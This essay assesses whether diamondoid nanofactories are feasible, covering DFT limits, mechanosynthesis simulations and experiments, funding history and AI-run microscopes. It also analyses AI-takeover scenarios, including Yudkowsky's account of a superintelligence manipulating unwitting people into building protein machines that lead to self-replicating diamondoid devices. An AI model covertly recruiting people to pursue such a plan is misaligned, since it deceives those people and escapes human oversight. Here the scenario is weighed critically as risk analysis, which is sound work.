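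### What the hardness proofs rule out

A superintelligence probably wouldn't find a shortcut that makes every such calculation both quick and exact. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that finding the lowest energy of interacting electrons is, in the worst case, as hard as any problem in a class called QMA. A quantum computer can quickly check a proposed answer to one of these problems, but computer scientists expect that no computer, quantum or otherwise, can always find the answer quickly. The proof also applies to DFT, because a quick and accurate formula for the exchange-correlation energy of every possible system would let a computer solve every problem in the class quickly.

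This limit would apply to any designer, though it depends on an unproven conjecture about QMA. It would rule out a fast method of calculation that works in every case, but it doesn't show that any particular tool is hard to simulate.

The difficult cases in the proof are very artificial grids of electrons, with a separately chosen magnetic field at each point, arranged so that finding the lowest energy means solving a puzzle. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also very hard in the worst case, yet mathematicians have found a route through one set of 85,900 points and proved that it is the shortest.

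Machine parts should also be easier to calculate than the worst cases because designers want molecules that settle quickly into the right arrangement. If a molecule settles within a microsecond, a large enough quantum computer could simulate the process in a reasonable time. An ordinary computer might still struggle, but designers can avoid molecules that are hard to calculate.

### The germanium tool on diamond

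Simulations of one proposed tool show how much results can depend on the method. The tool is a cage-shaped molecule in which two germanium atoms hold a pair of carbon atoms. A machine would press the pair onto bare diamond, where it would bond, and then pull the tool away. The first full study, from 2004, took more than 50,000 processor-hours. Freitas included it in his 2010 patent, *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*.

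Attaching the carbon to the diamond was easy, since it released about 3.7 eV. Detaching the tool from the carbon was much harder. If the carbon stayed on the diamond, the atoms would end with 0.66 eV more energy than they started with, whereas pulling the carbon off again would return them to their starting energy. The team concluded that the tool would be better at removing carbon pairs than at placing them.

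The team then simulated the motion of the atoms as the tool withdrew. In one of five runs, each lasting a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), the carbon stayed on the diamond. A version of the tool with silicon in place of germanium failed all five times.

Five simulated runs are weak evidence for the patent's estimate that the germanium tool would succeed about 20 percent of the time. One success in five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 62 percent. The withdrawals were also unrealistically fast, because moving a tool even 0.3 nm in a picosecond means pulling it at 300 metres a second. The team explained the one success by arguing that an energy penalty of about 1 eV is small beside the 17 eV of internal energy in the simulation. This explanation is weak because roughly 250 atoms share that energy, so each has less than 0.1 eV on average.

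Two years later, the results looked much better. Peng, Freitas and colleagues (2006) reported in *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* that the germanium tool could place carbon at up to 300 kelvin. The silicon version worked at 80 kelvin but not at 300. In further simulations, the germanium tool placed a second carbon pair a short distance from the first, then fitted a third into the gap between them. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Annotated Bibliography on Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, the study used over 100,000 processor-hours.

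The later result may be right even though leaving the carbon behind takes more energy, because a machine supplies energy by pulling, and the outcome depends on which bonds break first. But the second study only weakly confirms that the tool works, because both studies used the same software and the same general type of DFT. If that approximation gives the wrong strength for the germanium bonds, the error will appear in both studies.

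Peng and colleagues also modeled a version of the tip with tin. It seemed to deposit carbon reliably when they calculated only the lowest-energy arrangements, but it came out distorted. The tip also became distorted when they simulated the motion of the atoms at 300 kelvin, and the surface tended to attract its tin atoms. In this case, a designer could have seen from the first calculation, which took less computing, that the tool might work only once.

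Even for a single carbon pair on diamond, the calculated energy depended on the method. The pair can settle in a position slightly less stable than the best one. Freitas's patent gives the energy difference as 0.34 eV, but cites an earlier calculation by Sternberg and colleagues that gave 2.0 eV. This disagreement matters little at room temperature, because both calculations found that the pair could easily move to the better position. The choice of method matters more with two or three pairs, because some wrong arrangements would be stuck at room temperature. The patent lists 19 wrong arrangements for two pairs, of which five would be stuck, and 35 for three pairs, of which ten would be stuck.

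Designers could still use the simulations to reject bad tools and improve promising ones before making anything. The simulations showed that a single pair could land up to 0.05 nm off target in one direction and 0.1 nm in the other, but a pair going between two others could miss by only 0.03 nm in one direction. Peng and colleagues also found that adding a crossbar to the tool halved the uncertainty in the carbon's position.

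An experiment could show whether the germanium tool works, but nobody has done one. The Nanofactory Collaboration's bibliography lists many theoretical papers on diamond tools but has "No entries" under experiments with such tools.

### Two bonds too close to call

CBN's experiments on silicon can be compared with calculations. As the tool withdraws, the carbon stays on the surface only if the germanium-carbon bond breaks before the new silicon-carbon bond does.

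*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* gives calculated energies of 5.200 eV for the germanium-carbon bond and 5.139 eV for the silicon-carbon bond. By these figures, the slightly weaker silicon-carbon bond should break first. But in the experiment, the germanium-carbon bond usually broke instead, and the carbon stayed where the team wanted it in 184 of 197 trials.

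The difference of 0.061 eV is smaller than the usual error of DFT, so the calculation was effectively a tie. Blue and colleagues, also at CBN, calculated a difference of only 0.029 eV for the same pair of bonds and warned that such a small gap made the product hard to predict. Both calculations used small molecules in place of the real tool and surface.

Energy is also an incomplete guide to which bond breaks under a pull. Two bonds in a chain carry the same force, so the first to break is the one that withstands less force, even if it takes more energy to pull apart completely. In a simple standard model of a bond,

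greatest force a bond can withstand = √(stiffness × bond energy ÷ 8)

If two bonds have nearly equal energies, the softer one should break first. The vibration frequencies in Freitas's patent, which are for a different tool, suggest that a germanium-carbon bond is about a third less stiff than a silicon-carbon bond, so it would break at roughly four fifths of the force. This rough estimate may explain why comparing energies favoured the wrong bond.

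CBN's fuller simulation got the right answer. It used DFT for the reacting atoms and a less computationally demanding method for those around them, and tracked the energy as the tool approached and withdrew. The germanium-carbon bond broke, and the carbon tipped over into the observed position. This is good evidence that a more complete calculation can succeed where a simple one fails, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand, because the team presented it as an explanation of the experiment.

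The experiment's 184 successes don't measure how often the germanium-carbon bond broke on the first pull. If the silicon-carbon bond broke instead, the tool and surface would return to their original state and the attempt would look as though nothing had happened. The team would then press 0.05 nm deeper and try again.

The surroundings also made a large difference. On bare silicon, the same tool often pulled out a silicon atom instead of leaving its carbon, but the team believes this happened only once in 351 attempts on the prepared surface. A list of bond energies could not have predicted that change, since the energies were almost the same in both papers. To predict it, a simulation would have to include the surrounding atoms and the path of the tool.

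Blue and colleagues' redesigned tool for removing silicon was much easier to predict. Its bond to the carbon pair was about 0.3 eV stronger than the silicon-carbon bond, and the tool behaved as expected in every trial. Calculation worked well because the redesign made the difference in bond strength larger than the calculation's likely error.

### Faster models and better theorists

Even an accurate calculation is of little use if it takes too long. To simulate moving atoms, a computer has to work out the force on each atom about once every femtosecond (a quadrillionth of a second). An operation lasting a microsecond would need a billion such steps. If each step took a minute with density functional theory (DFT), the simulation would take about 1,900 years.

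Machine-learned models of atomic forces can make each step thousands of times faster. If a step took a thousandth of a second, the same simulation would take 12 days. Developers run DFT on many arrangements of atoms, then train a neural network to predict the forces from the positions of neighbouring atoms. In May 2025, Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, a set of more than 100 million DFT calculations on molecules of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took about six billion processor-hours, or 60,000 times as many as the 2006 study of the germanium tool used.

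A model trained on DFT learns DFT's errors, so it would probably repeat the tie between CBN's two bonds, although it would run much faster. It may also fail on arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data, such as a strained tool halfway through breaking a bond on diamond.

Other researchers are using machine learning to reduce the errors in DFT. In June 2025, Microsoft researchers described Skala, a neural network that calculates the exchange-correlation energy. They trained it on more accurate calculations for small molecules, and it predicted the energy needed to separate such molecules into atoms with an average error of about 0.04 eV. This improvement required no new experiments on those molecules. If the same accuracy carried over to surfaces and half-broken bonds, calculation could settle many of the questions that the 2004 and 2006 studies left open.

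AI systems are also becoming very good at theory. Chandra and colleagues, in *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer to 49, for under $3 each on average. Several of its answers seemed wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. A shortage of skilled theorists is therefore unlikely to delay the design of tools for long.

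But the problems in that test were well defined. Anyone simulating a new tool also has to decide which approximation to trust and where the atoms start. CBN's simulation, for example, shows only one of several ways the tool's legs might attach to the silicon. With better mathematics, researchers can work out the consequences of each, but they have to look at a real tool to find out which one has occurred.

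### Whether a design could work the first time

The fullest argument that experiments are unavoidable is a 2023 LessWrong post, *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*. According to the post, the known laws of physics probably describe a working nanobot completely, but probably no one could simulate a whole one from them. In practice, scientists use simplified models and check them against experiments. The post concludes that an AI would need to build prototypes and learn how they failed, which could delay it by years but might not stop it.

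According to the post, an experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because engineers already know very well how its chips behave, but nanomachine designers have no such parts. One reply is that these designers would need detailed calculations only for the basic parts. Engineers simulate the flow of charge inside a transistor, for instance, but use a much simpler model of the transistor when they design a circuit.

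Both positions imply that designing a large machine becomes much easier once its parts are well understood, but they differ over whether calculation alone can provide that understanding. Calculation is more likely to be enough for a thick, slow-moving gear that never breaks a bond than for the tip of a tool, where bonds have to break in the right order.

Another reply, evidently by Yudkowsky, compares this scepticism with claims he recalls from 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. He had argued only that a superintelligence could choose special proteins that fold predictably. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is far from superintelligent, later predicted the structures of most natural proteins with high accuracy.

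AlphaFold is good evidence that a problem can be solvable even when exact simulation is too slow, but much weaker evidence that an AI can do without experiments. DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 protein structures that researchers had determined in laboratories over several decades. No comparable collection of results exists for diamond tools. An AI could generate its own training data by calculation, but it would then need a measure of how accurate those calculations were.

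Existing results can also fit more than one explanation. When CBN's team made its second four-atom chain, the same wrong product kept forming. The team could not tell whether the new carbon had bonded to the finished chain next to its target, or had bonded in the right place and then joined the neighbouring chain as it settled. A better theorist might rule out one explanation by calculation, but if the calculated energies are too close, only another experiment will help.

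A strong reasoner might not need many tests, however. A reliable test with two possible results can at best halve a list of explanations, so 20 well-chosen tests could in principle pick out one from a million. Measurements that give a number can narrow the list faster. This approach takes far fewer tests than changing one thing at a time, provided that the right explanation is on the list and the results are reliable. Some tests are usually still necessary, because if two models agree with all the existing data and no feasible calculation separates them, thinking for longer won't identify the right one.

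An AI could also try many designs at once, though this would help much less if it had chosen them all using the same faulty approximation. Some experiments also have to wait for others. Even a team with many microscopes can't test how a tool adds a second layer of carbon until the team has made the first layer.

The best way to reduce the number of experiments is to choose designs that work despite the designer's ignorance. One of the replies quotes Drexler's 2013 book, "Radical Abundance", on how engineers do this. Nobody can predict every crack in an aircraft's wing, so engineers make the wing strong enough to survive the cracks they expect. They also contain what they can't predict, as when a pipe carries water to a tap even though nobody can calculate exactly how the water swirls inside it.

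Drexler and the chemist Damian Allis applied this approach to a carbon-placing tool in 2005. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's bibliography, they designed it so that transferring a carbon pair would release more than 1.6 eV on average, whereas the germanium tool's transfer would require 0.66 eV. They calculated that the transfer would fail about once in 10<sup>24</sup> operations at room temperature. If they had overestimated the energy margin by 0.5 eV, a serious error even for DFT, the failure rate would rise by a factor of about 250 million, to about one in 4 × 10<sup>15</sup>. That is still lower than the rate Drexler wanted for his robot arm.

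That makes the tool much more likely than the germanium one to work the first time. But the margin only protects against the carbon failing to transfer. The tool could still react with the wrong atom, or the surface could rearrange afterwards. The aircraft comparison also has a weakness, because engineers know from long experience with metal how much margin a wing needs. Drexler himself writes that no one calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up in a table or pull a sample in a machine until it breaks.

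Nobody knows how few experiments a superintelligence would need. Better calculations and wider margins could eliminate a large share of the trials human researchers would need, and perhaps nearly all of them for simple, stiff parts. A complete diamond-building machine is much less likely to work the first time, because its designer would be relying on hundreds of reactions that no one has observed, and a single unexpected reaction could stop the machine.

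## Tools, money, labour and the route from here

Even with a flawless design, a diamond-building machine would be very hard to build today, because the best tool for making its parts would be another machine of the same kind. This need for precise machines to build precise machines is the bootstrapping problem. The Nanofactory Collaboration, for example, wants to build its factory from the same sort of diamondoid parts that the factory would make.

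### Getting the first machine

Toolmakers have already solved a version of the bootstrapping problem, which is how to make a tool more precise than the ones they start with. In nineteenth-century Britain, they learned to make very flat metal plates without a flat plate to copy, by scraping three plates against one another in pairs until every pair matched. Two plates can match if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can all match only if they are flat. Bootstrapping is therefore an engineering difficulty, not a physical limit.

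Builders of molecular machines also have a head start, because chemists can already make small molecules with every atom in the right place. CBN's tools are made in ordinary flasks. One milligram of a tool with a molecular weight of about 1,000 contains about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> copies of it.

Nobody knows how to make a diamond gear or robot arm in a flask. In a three-year study finished in 2007, the Collaboration worked out nine tools and 65 reaction sequences for making parts like these. In theory, the set can build diamond and carbon nanotubes, reload its own tools and copy all nine. Someone would still have to make the first few tools another way, and nobody has shown that the reactions work on diamond.

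If one machine could copy itself, the 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> devices that a nanofactory needs might follow quickly. Reaching that number takes about 52 doublings, which would take about six days at Drexler's rate of one doubling in under three hours, or a little over four years at one doubling a month. Most of the work would therefore go into the first machine that can copy itself, which needs an arm, a way to control its movements, and a way to join finished parts.

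### From microscopes or from proteins

Advocates of molecular nanotechnology disagree about how to develop it. Freitas wants to build diamond directly, by improving scanning probe microscopes until they can do reliable mechanosynthesis. Drexler prefers to start with proteins or DNA that fold into useful shapes by themselves, then use machines made from these molecules to build stiffer machines.

On the direct route, experimenters can use each reaction they master, such as adding carbon to diamond in a vacuum, in the final process. But a microscope usually works on one site at a time and is billions of times bulkier than the arm it is meant to build. The protein route starts with huge numbers of machines, since a test tube can hold trillions of identical folded molecules. But these molecules are floppy and mostly work in water, so the builders have to stop using them at some point.

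When Open Philanthropy interviewed specialists in 2015, Drexler, Jones and the bioengineer Adam Marblestone all thought the soft route more promising, while Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the hard one. Jones expects soft machines to lead to better soft machines but, unlike Drexler, doubts that anyone could get from them to diamond.

He explained why in the last of his *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. The change would join "two completely incompatible environments, and two incompatible design philosophies", and he could not see how it would happen. The environments are water and a very clean vacuum. One design philosophy is to use bending and heat, as proteins do, and the other is to resist them, as stiff diamond parts must.

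Drexler responds that the change can be made in stages. The last chapter of "Nanosystems" works backwards from a diamondoid factory to smaller and simpler machines, and from those to softer ones that work in a liquid. Each generation would have to build only the next one, with slightly stiffer materials or in somewhat drier surroundings.

The objection about environments has a fairly good answer. Some enzymes already work in almost dry solvents, and some algae build glass-like shells in water. One of Jones's readers pointed to work on silsesquioxanes, small cubic building blocks that are part mineral and part organic. A single machine also doesn't have to work in both wet and dry environments, because its owner can move the workpiece between them. Foresight Institute's *Integrated Molecular Machines* (2018) describes a project, proposed by a team at a 2018 workshop, that would move a workpiece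 from a vacuum into a solution. A microscope would place two atoms on silicon in the vacuum as a template. The team would then put the silicon into the solution, where DNA structures of about a million atoms would attach at the marked points.

Drexler's answer is weaker on design. A machine halfway between protein and diamond might be too stiff to change shape like an enzyme and too floppy to aim a tool. He also doesn't specify the reactions that would lead from one stage to the next. Jones asked for a concrete proposal because he couldn't judge the idea without one, and until somebody supplies it, the soft route to diamond remains unsettled. If that route failed, the direct one would still be open.

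### The schedule that slipped

The Nanofactory Collaboration chose the direct route, planning to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, program the process to assemble parts, and then run large numbers of assembly lines at once. It expected to finish these stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Jones thought at the time that even a 15-year timeline for the technology was "simply not credible".

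The schedule assumed ideal funding, which the Collaboration put at $1 million to $5 million a year for the first five years. It never had that much. It valued its members' time and equipment at about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007 and about $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010, a total of less than $4 million in ten years. Most of the increase came from a British research council's support for Moriarty's experiments, which never got as far as placing carbon on diamond. In 2010 the Collaboration had 25 participants in four countries, who relied on their own money or their employers'.

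The Collaboration had not reached the first stage by the end of 2023, and its website now describes its long-term goal in the past tense. By then, some of its leading members had found a richer backer. According to a biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a scientist joined a firm called Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, along with two prominent advocates of diamondoid nanotechnology. The Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints currency and passports, acquired the firm in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies.

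Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, reported that the company's five-year project would cost 220 million Canadian dollars, of which the Canadian government would pay 40 million. If the company spent as planned, its annual budget was roughly 40 times what the Collaboration had in its best years. Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills* reports that the company had about 70 staff and planned to have nearly 300, and quotes a hope of establishing "within the next year or two" that the technology is possible.

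CBN reported placing carbon with a molecular tool in 2026, about seven years later. Freitas and Merkle coauthored the main papers, so Biostasis reasonably treats the experiments as a continuation of their earlier theoretical work. In 2025 the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where both were senior fellows, published what the Collaboration calls the first comprehensive plan for reaching a working nanofactory. With far more money, the same approach led to real mechanosynthesis, though on silicon and well behind the original schedule.

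### An AI system at the microscope

Arranging atoms by hand takes a lot of skilled attention. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have measured how much of it an AI system can take over. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025; published in a journal in 2026), Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues used a scanning tunnelling microscope to slide carbon monoxide molecules across copper at 9.7 kelvin.

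The system repeats a short cycle:

1. It scans the surface, and an image-recognition program finds the molecules.
2. Another program assigns a molecule to each target, keeping the distances short.
3. A learning program chooses the voltage, the current and the speed of the tip.
4. The tip comes down close to a molecule and moves towards the target, and the system scans again.

The learning program earned up to 10 points for moving a molecule closer to the target and 100 for getting it within a set distance, 0.3 nanometres in one test. It learned first from moves with randomly chosen settings, then from its own results. The team also made the tip follow the rows of copper atoms, along which molecules slide more easily.

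The largest structure was a pattern of 37 molecules that confined the electrons on the copper's surface so that they behaved like those in graphene, a single layer of graphite. According to the US Department of Energy's announcement in AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), building it took about 900 attempts over 25 hours, and each move lasted roughly a minute. That is about 24 attempts per molecule.

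The announcement opens with a claim that the system worked for more than 25 hours straight without a human operator. This is misleading, since it later explains that someone still has to repair the tip occasionally, and the researchers marked several such interruptions while building the pattern. People also labelled about 100 training images, arranged a small piece of the pattern by hand to calibrate the microscope, and retrained the program when they fitted a new tip. Narasimha and colleagues accurately call their method "semi-automated".

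The system saved labour more than time. IBM's researchers needed many hours, if not days, to place 35 atoms in 1989, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers reprogram materials quickly rearranging their atoms*, so 37 molecules in 25 hours is not obviously faster. The task was also much easier than mechanosynthesis. Carbon monoxide binds to copper weakly enough to slide, so an operator can push a misplaced molecule again, whereas the carbon pairs in CBN's experiments form strong bonds where they land.

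Researchers are also starting to automate chemical reactions. *AI-driven single-molecule lithography towards programmable molecular radical lattices* describes a program that learned which microscope settings would remove hydrogen from a molecule in a single step.

Other methods are much faster. Schofield and colleagues report that a microscope can strip hydrogen from silicon with atomic precision at about 100 atoms a second. These jobs aren't equivalent, but their speeds suggest roughly how long four million operations would take, one for each atom in Drexler's arm.

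| Method | Rate | Time for four million operations |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge's system, counting only finished placements | 37 in 25 hours | about 300 years |
| The same system if every move succeeded | about one a minute | about 8 years |
| Removing hydrogen from silicon | about 100 a second | 11 hours |
| Drexler's proposed arm | a million a second | 4 seconds |

A single microscope could therefore build one arm in a reasonable time if it could add carbon as quickly as today's instruments remove hydrogen. Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from failed attempts, which better control could reduce. The rest depends mainly on the instrument.

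### What intelligence and money would shorten

Skilled labour is the easiest part of the effort for an AI to replace. Oak Ridge's programs already choose the settings and read the images, and they can run overnight. The possible gains are larger with electron microscopes, which can also move atoms. According to Schofield and colleagues' roadmap, a human operator takes seconds over each step, while the instrument should manage hundreds of steps a second. A company with enough money can also hire more skilled people. A person or a capable robot still has to load samples and repair equipment.

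Making a new tool molecule can easily take chemists weeks or months, because they may need a dozen reactions in a row, with purification after each. A better chemist would choose a shorter sequence and make fewer useless molecules, and a laboratory with more money could make many versions at once. Neither would cut the time for a given reaction from a day to a minute, though choosing a better reaction sometimes would.

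Money is the more direct remedy for a shortage of instrument time, since a laboratory with ten microscopes can run ten experiments at once. Better engineering would also make each microscope faster. The weight of an ordinary scanner limits the tip to moving up and down about a thousand times a second. Schofield and colleagues expect a much lighter scanner, made like a microchip, to raise this about tenfold. They consider the tip a bigger problem, because its metal atoms can move even at room temperature and change its shape. An AI that reliably repaired tips would have removed the main reason for human help at Oak Ridge, but a tip that kept its shape would be better.

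Some work has to happen in order, however many people or microscopes are available. Suppose a nanofactory took 100 rounds of design and testing, each depending on the one before. The project would last 25 years at three months a round, or about two years at one week a round. Money can shorten a round, up to a point, by paying for faster synthesis and spare equipment. Greater intelligence could do more by reducing the number of rounds, if good calculations replaced some of the tests. But neither can make a round start before the experimental result it depends on is available.

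To run many tips in parallel, Schofield and colleagues suggest developing a small array of four or nine tips, then repeating it to make larger arrays. Every tip needs its own control circuit and roughly 100 volts to move it, which is expensive, but money and good design could probably produce arrays of thousands. Chipmakers already produce much larger numbers of devices without self-copying machines. A leading chip has more than 100 billion transistors, so 50,000 chips contain as many transistors as a nanofactory would have devices. Chipmakers do this by using light to print whole patterns at once. But the most advanced light-based method may soon reach a resolution of about 8 nanometres, which is over 50 times the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. For parts with every atom in place, nobody has found a substitute for machines that build more machines. Making 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>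 arms one by one would cost $50 trillion even at a cent each, which is more than any budget could pay.

Work on other materials suggests that experiments need not be slow and cold. MIT (2026) announced a way to move tens of thousands of individual atoms inside a material in minutes, at room temperature. The method rearranges atoms already in a solid and does not add new ones, so it isn't a way to build a diamond part. But it shows that changing the method can increase speed far more than having a better operator use the old one.

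### Difficulty or neglect

Drexler published his first paper on molecular machinery in 1981, and 45 years later nobody has built an assembler. Sceptics take this as a sign that the idea is too difficult, and supporters reply that almost no one has tried.

Drexler told Open Philanthropy that progress had stalled because researchers could not agree on whether the machines were feasible or how to develop them. He and Chris Phoenix thought substantial investment and agreement on a route might produce a powerful version of the technology within a decade. Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science is hard, though he accepted that ambitious and uncertain projects also struggle to get funding.

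Past spending gives supporters a reasonable case. The US government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion in 2015 but no focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing. The National Research Council's 2006 review suggests one reason, which is that Drexler's questions lay outside both ordinary science, which looks for new knowledge, and ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. According to Foresight Institute's *Consortium for atomically precise manufacturing awarded $9.7M to develop advanced nanotechnology*, however, a US consortium received $9.7 million in 2008 with support from the defence research agency DARPA. The Department of Energy's funding for the field also rose from $180,000 to $20 million between 2016 and 2018.

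Jones, who sat on funding panels, denied that there was any conspiracy against the idea. In the comments below his six challenges, he wrote that few scientists applied for such grants because very few thought the idea had "the remotest chance of working". He would reject a $50 million proposal but award $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to return in two years, which was a sensible offer. His explanation is also compatible with Drexler's, because scientists who doubt an idea don't test it, and without tests they have no reason to change their minds.

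But counting only projects with Drexler's goal understates the effort. Jones argued that ordinary nanoscience bears directly on the proposals in "Nanosystems", and thousands of researchers with other goals have spent decades studying surfaces and microscope tips. They had a strong incentive to make a tip that keeps its shape, and they are still looking for one. Their lack of success is better evidence of difficulty than the lack of a nanofactory, because hardly anyone was trying to build a nanofactory.

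CBN provides the best test so far. Jones estimated in 2015 that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field, and CBN alone planned to spend roughly that much in five. It achieved reactions that the Collaboration could only simulate, so neglect probably explains much of the delay before 2017. Yet after several years its largest carbon pattern had 18 atoms, which suggests that the later stages are difficult even for a well-funded team. If such a team spent another decade without adding carbon to diamond, neglect would no longer be a convincing explanation for the lack of progress.

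## What greater intelligence could and could not remove

CBN's team has spent several years and a large budget learning to place carbon on silicon, and it is still far from a nanofactory. Some scenarios of AI catastrophe assume that a superintelligence could finish the work in months or even days. It would design better machines than people do, but design is only part of the remaining work.

### From designed proteins to diamond

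Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the scenario in his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. An AI designs proteins and gets people who don't realise they are working for it to make and combine them. The proteins form a simple machine, which builds more capable machinery. That machinery builds diamondoid replicators, which run on sunlight and take raw materials from the air. In an earlier version, Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week from when the AI learned to predict how proteins fold.

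He calls the scenario a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence would do at least this well and might find a better way. Showing that one stage fails would therefore not prove that people are safe. But the scenario is a valid lower bound only if every stage works, and the stages face different kinds of obstacles.

| Stage | Main obstacles | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the proteins | Predicting what a new protein machine will do, which is harder than predicting its shape | Engineering difficulty, shrinking quickly |
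| Having them made | Suppliers, equipment, delivery times and willing people | Engineering difficulty |
| Using them to build stiffer machinery | Nobody has specified the reactions or shown how to move from wet to dry conditions | Unsettled question |
| Building diamondoid replicators | Untested reactions on diamond, rigid pumps, friction and damage, all in a dirty environment | Unsettled question, subject to physical limits on energy and accuracy |

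AI has already made a large difference to the first stage. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler writes that protein design held up his proposed route for 40 years, and that AlphaFold and programs that generate new proteins have now removed the obstacle. But he writes that the chain of developments after that "remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices. If five generations each took only a month to build and test, the sequence would take five months, about 20 times as long as Yudkowsky once imagined.

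### Whether physics permits the machines

Yudkowsky and Soares make the general case on the website If Anyone Builds It. Their argument has four premises:

- Physics permits machines far better than living cells.
- The remaining obstacles are mostly intellectual.
- A superintelligence would think thousands of times faster than people.
- Physical tests would slow it only modestly.

They call their conclusion a "best guess" and say that the argument of their book does not depend on it.

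The evidence for the first premise is strong if the premise covers machines of any kind. Molecular machines can copy themselves, as cells do, and evolution has sampled only a small part of what is possible. The computational physicist who reviewed diamond mechanosynthesis in 2023 is a critic of the scenario, but thought it more than 95 percent likely that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is possible.

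He put the chance for diamondoid machines at no more than 10 percent, because a single unworkable step would stop the whole process and he had already found problems such as tools that might fuse. One of his readers put the chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle at about 80 percent. Both numbers are guesses. Fused tools would be a flaw in a particular design, so they are weak grounds for ruling out every diamond machine, but the reader had no working design to cite.

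Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" makes people worry that nobody knows how to assemble diamond. The physicist pointed out that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, and that weak forces are often an advantage in machines that have to pick things up and let them go.

The first premise is easier to defend if the replicator need not be made of diamond, because a wider choice of materials makes it more likely that some better replicator exists. But the premise then supports the argument less. The calculations in "Nanosystems" are for stiff, diamond-like parts, so they don't show much about what a softer replicator could do, and it might be only a somewhat improved bacterium.

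### Whether the remaining obstacles are intellectual

According to *If Anyone Builds It*, working out how to build such machines "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge". Richard Jones offers a reply to this in *The slow road to digital matter*. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that full molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2025, and Jones considers three explanations for why it didn't.

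One political explanation for the lack of progress is that a hostile scientific establishment blocked the work. Jones accepts that AI could plausibly solve the problem quickly if this were true. He doesn't believe the explanation, because scientists can make their careers by proving a Nobel laureate wrong, and arguments among Americans would not have stopped China. This shows that the machines are not easy to build, though work on them could also be neglected.

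Another explanation is that Drexler and his followers underestimated how hard their ideas would be to carry out. Jones holds this view, and he sees little progress on the six challenges he set out two decades ago.

The last difficulty is conceptual. Jones has long argued that engineers should copy the way cells use the jostling of molecules in water, instead of resisting it as Drexler's machines would. Jones writes that if progress is slow because researchers have learned the wrong lessons from biology, "it's not clear that AI will help".

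Jones's conceptual explanation is a weak reason to doubt what a superintelligence could do, because a better thinker should be good at noticing and dropping a bad concept. The AI could instead start from things that already work, such as DNA structures or the fatty particles that carried messenger RNA in COVID-19 vaccines. His argument therefore counts mainly against an AI that insists on building Drexler's machines.

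The practical explanation is harder to rebut by appealing to greater intelligence. A superintelligence might have foreseen the trouble Moriarty's group had with diamond and chosen silicon from the start, which would have saved ten months. It would still have needed a clean surface, a working microscope and someone to repair the tip.

Experts can also be wrong about which reactions matter. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers were outstanding physicists, but they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would be inert. They therefore expected an explosion of 6 megatons, and discovered their mistake when the test produced 15.

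A better designer might well have questioned the assumption about lithium. But nobody in 1954 could reliably calculate the rate of that reaction from basic theory, so the designer would have had to measure it. A small laboratory experiment would have been enough. In this case, greater intelligence could have prevented the disaster, but it could not have removed the need for an experiment.

Calculation can sometimes settle a question without experiment. Nielsen also recalls that in 1946 physicists investigated whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it could not. Even assuming unfavourable values for the reactions they hadn't measured, they found that the air would lose heat faster than the reactions produced it. Assembler designers can use similarly unfavourable assumptions where they have a large margin, as Drexler and Allis tried to do with their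 carbon-placing tool.

### Thinking ten thousand times faster

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence running on existing computers to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains the figure. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even a fast neuron fires about a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. If a computer needed a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neuron firing, it would still be 10,000 times faster. The page says the comparison is not meant as a prediction.

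*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that a transistor's switching speed is a poor guide to how quickly an AI reaches a conclusion. The number of calculations the whole machine can do per second matters more. By a common estimate, the human brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup>, roughly as many as one Nvidia H100 chip. This is a good criticism of how Yudkowsky and Soares get their number, but it doesn't show that AIs must think at human speed, since a developer can spread one AI across many chips or run many copies at once.

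The exact number turns out to matter less than either side suggests. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* uses the example of a three-hour shopping trip, of which two hours are spent travelling on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop stays the same, so the trip takes 72 minutes. For a research project,

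total time = waiting time + thinking time ÷ how much faster the AI thinks

where waiting time includes everything that faster thought doesn't shorten, such as experiments, deliveries and construction. The table applies this to a project that would take people 20 years.

| Share of the 20 years spent waiting | AI that thinks 100 times faster | AI that thinks 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
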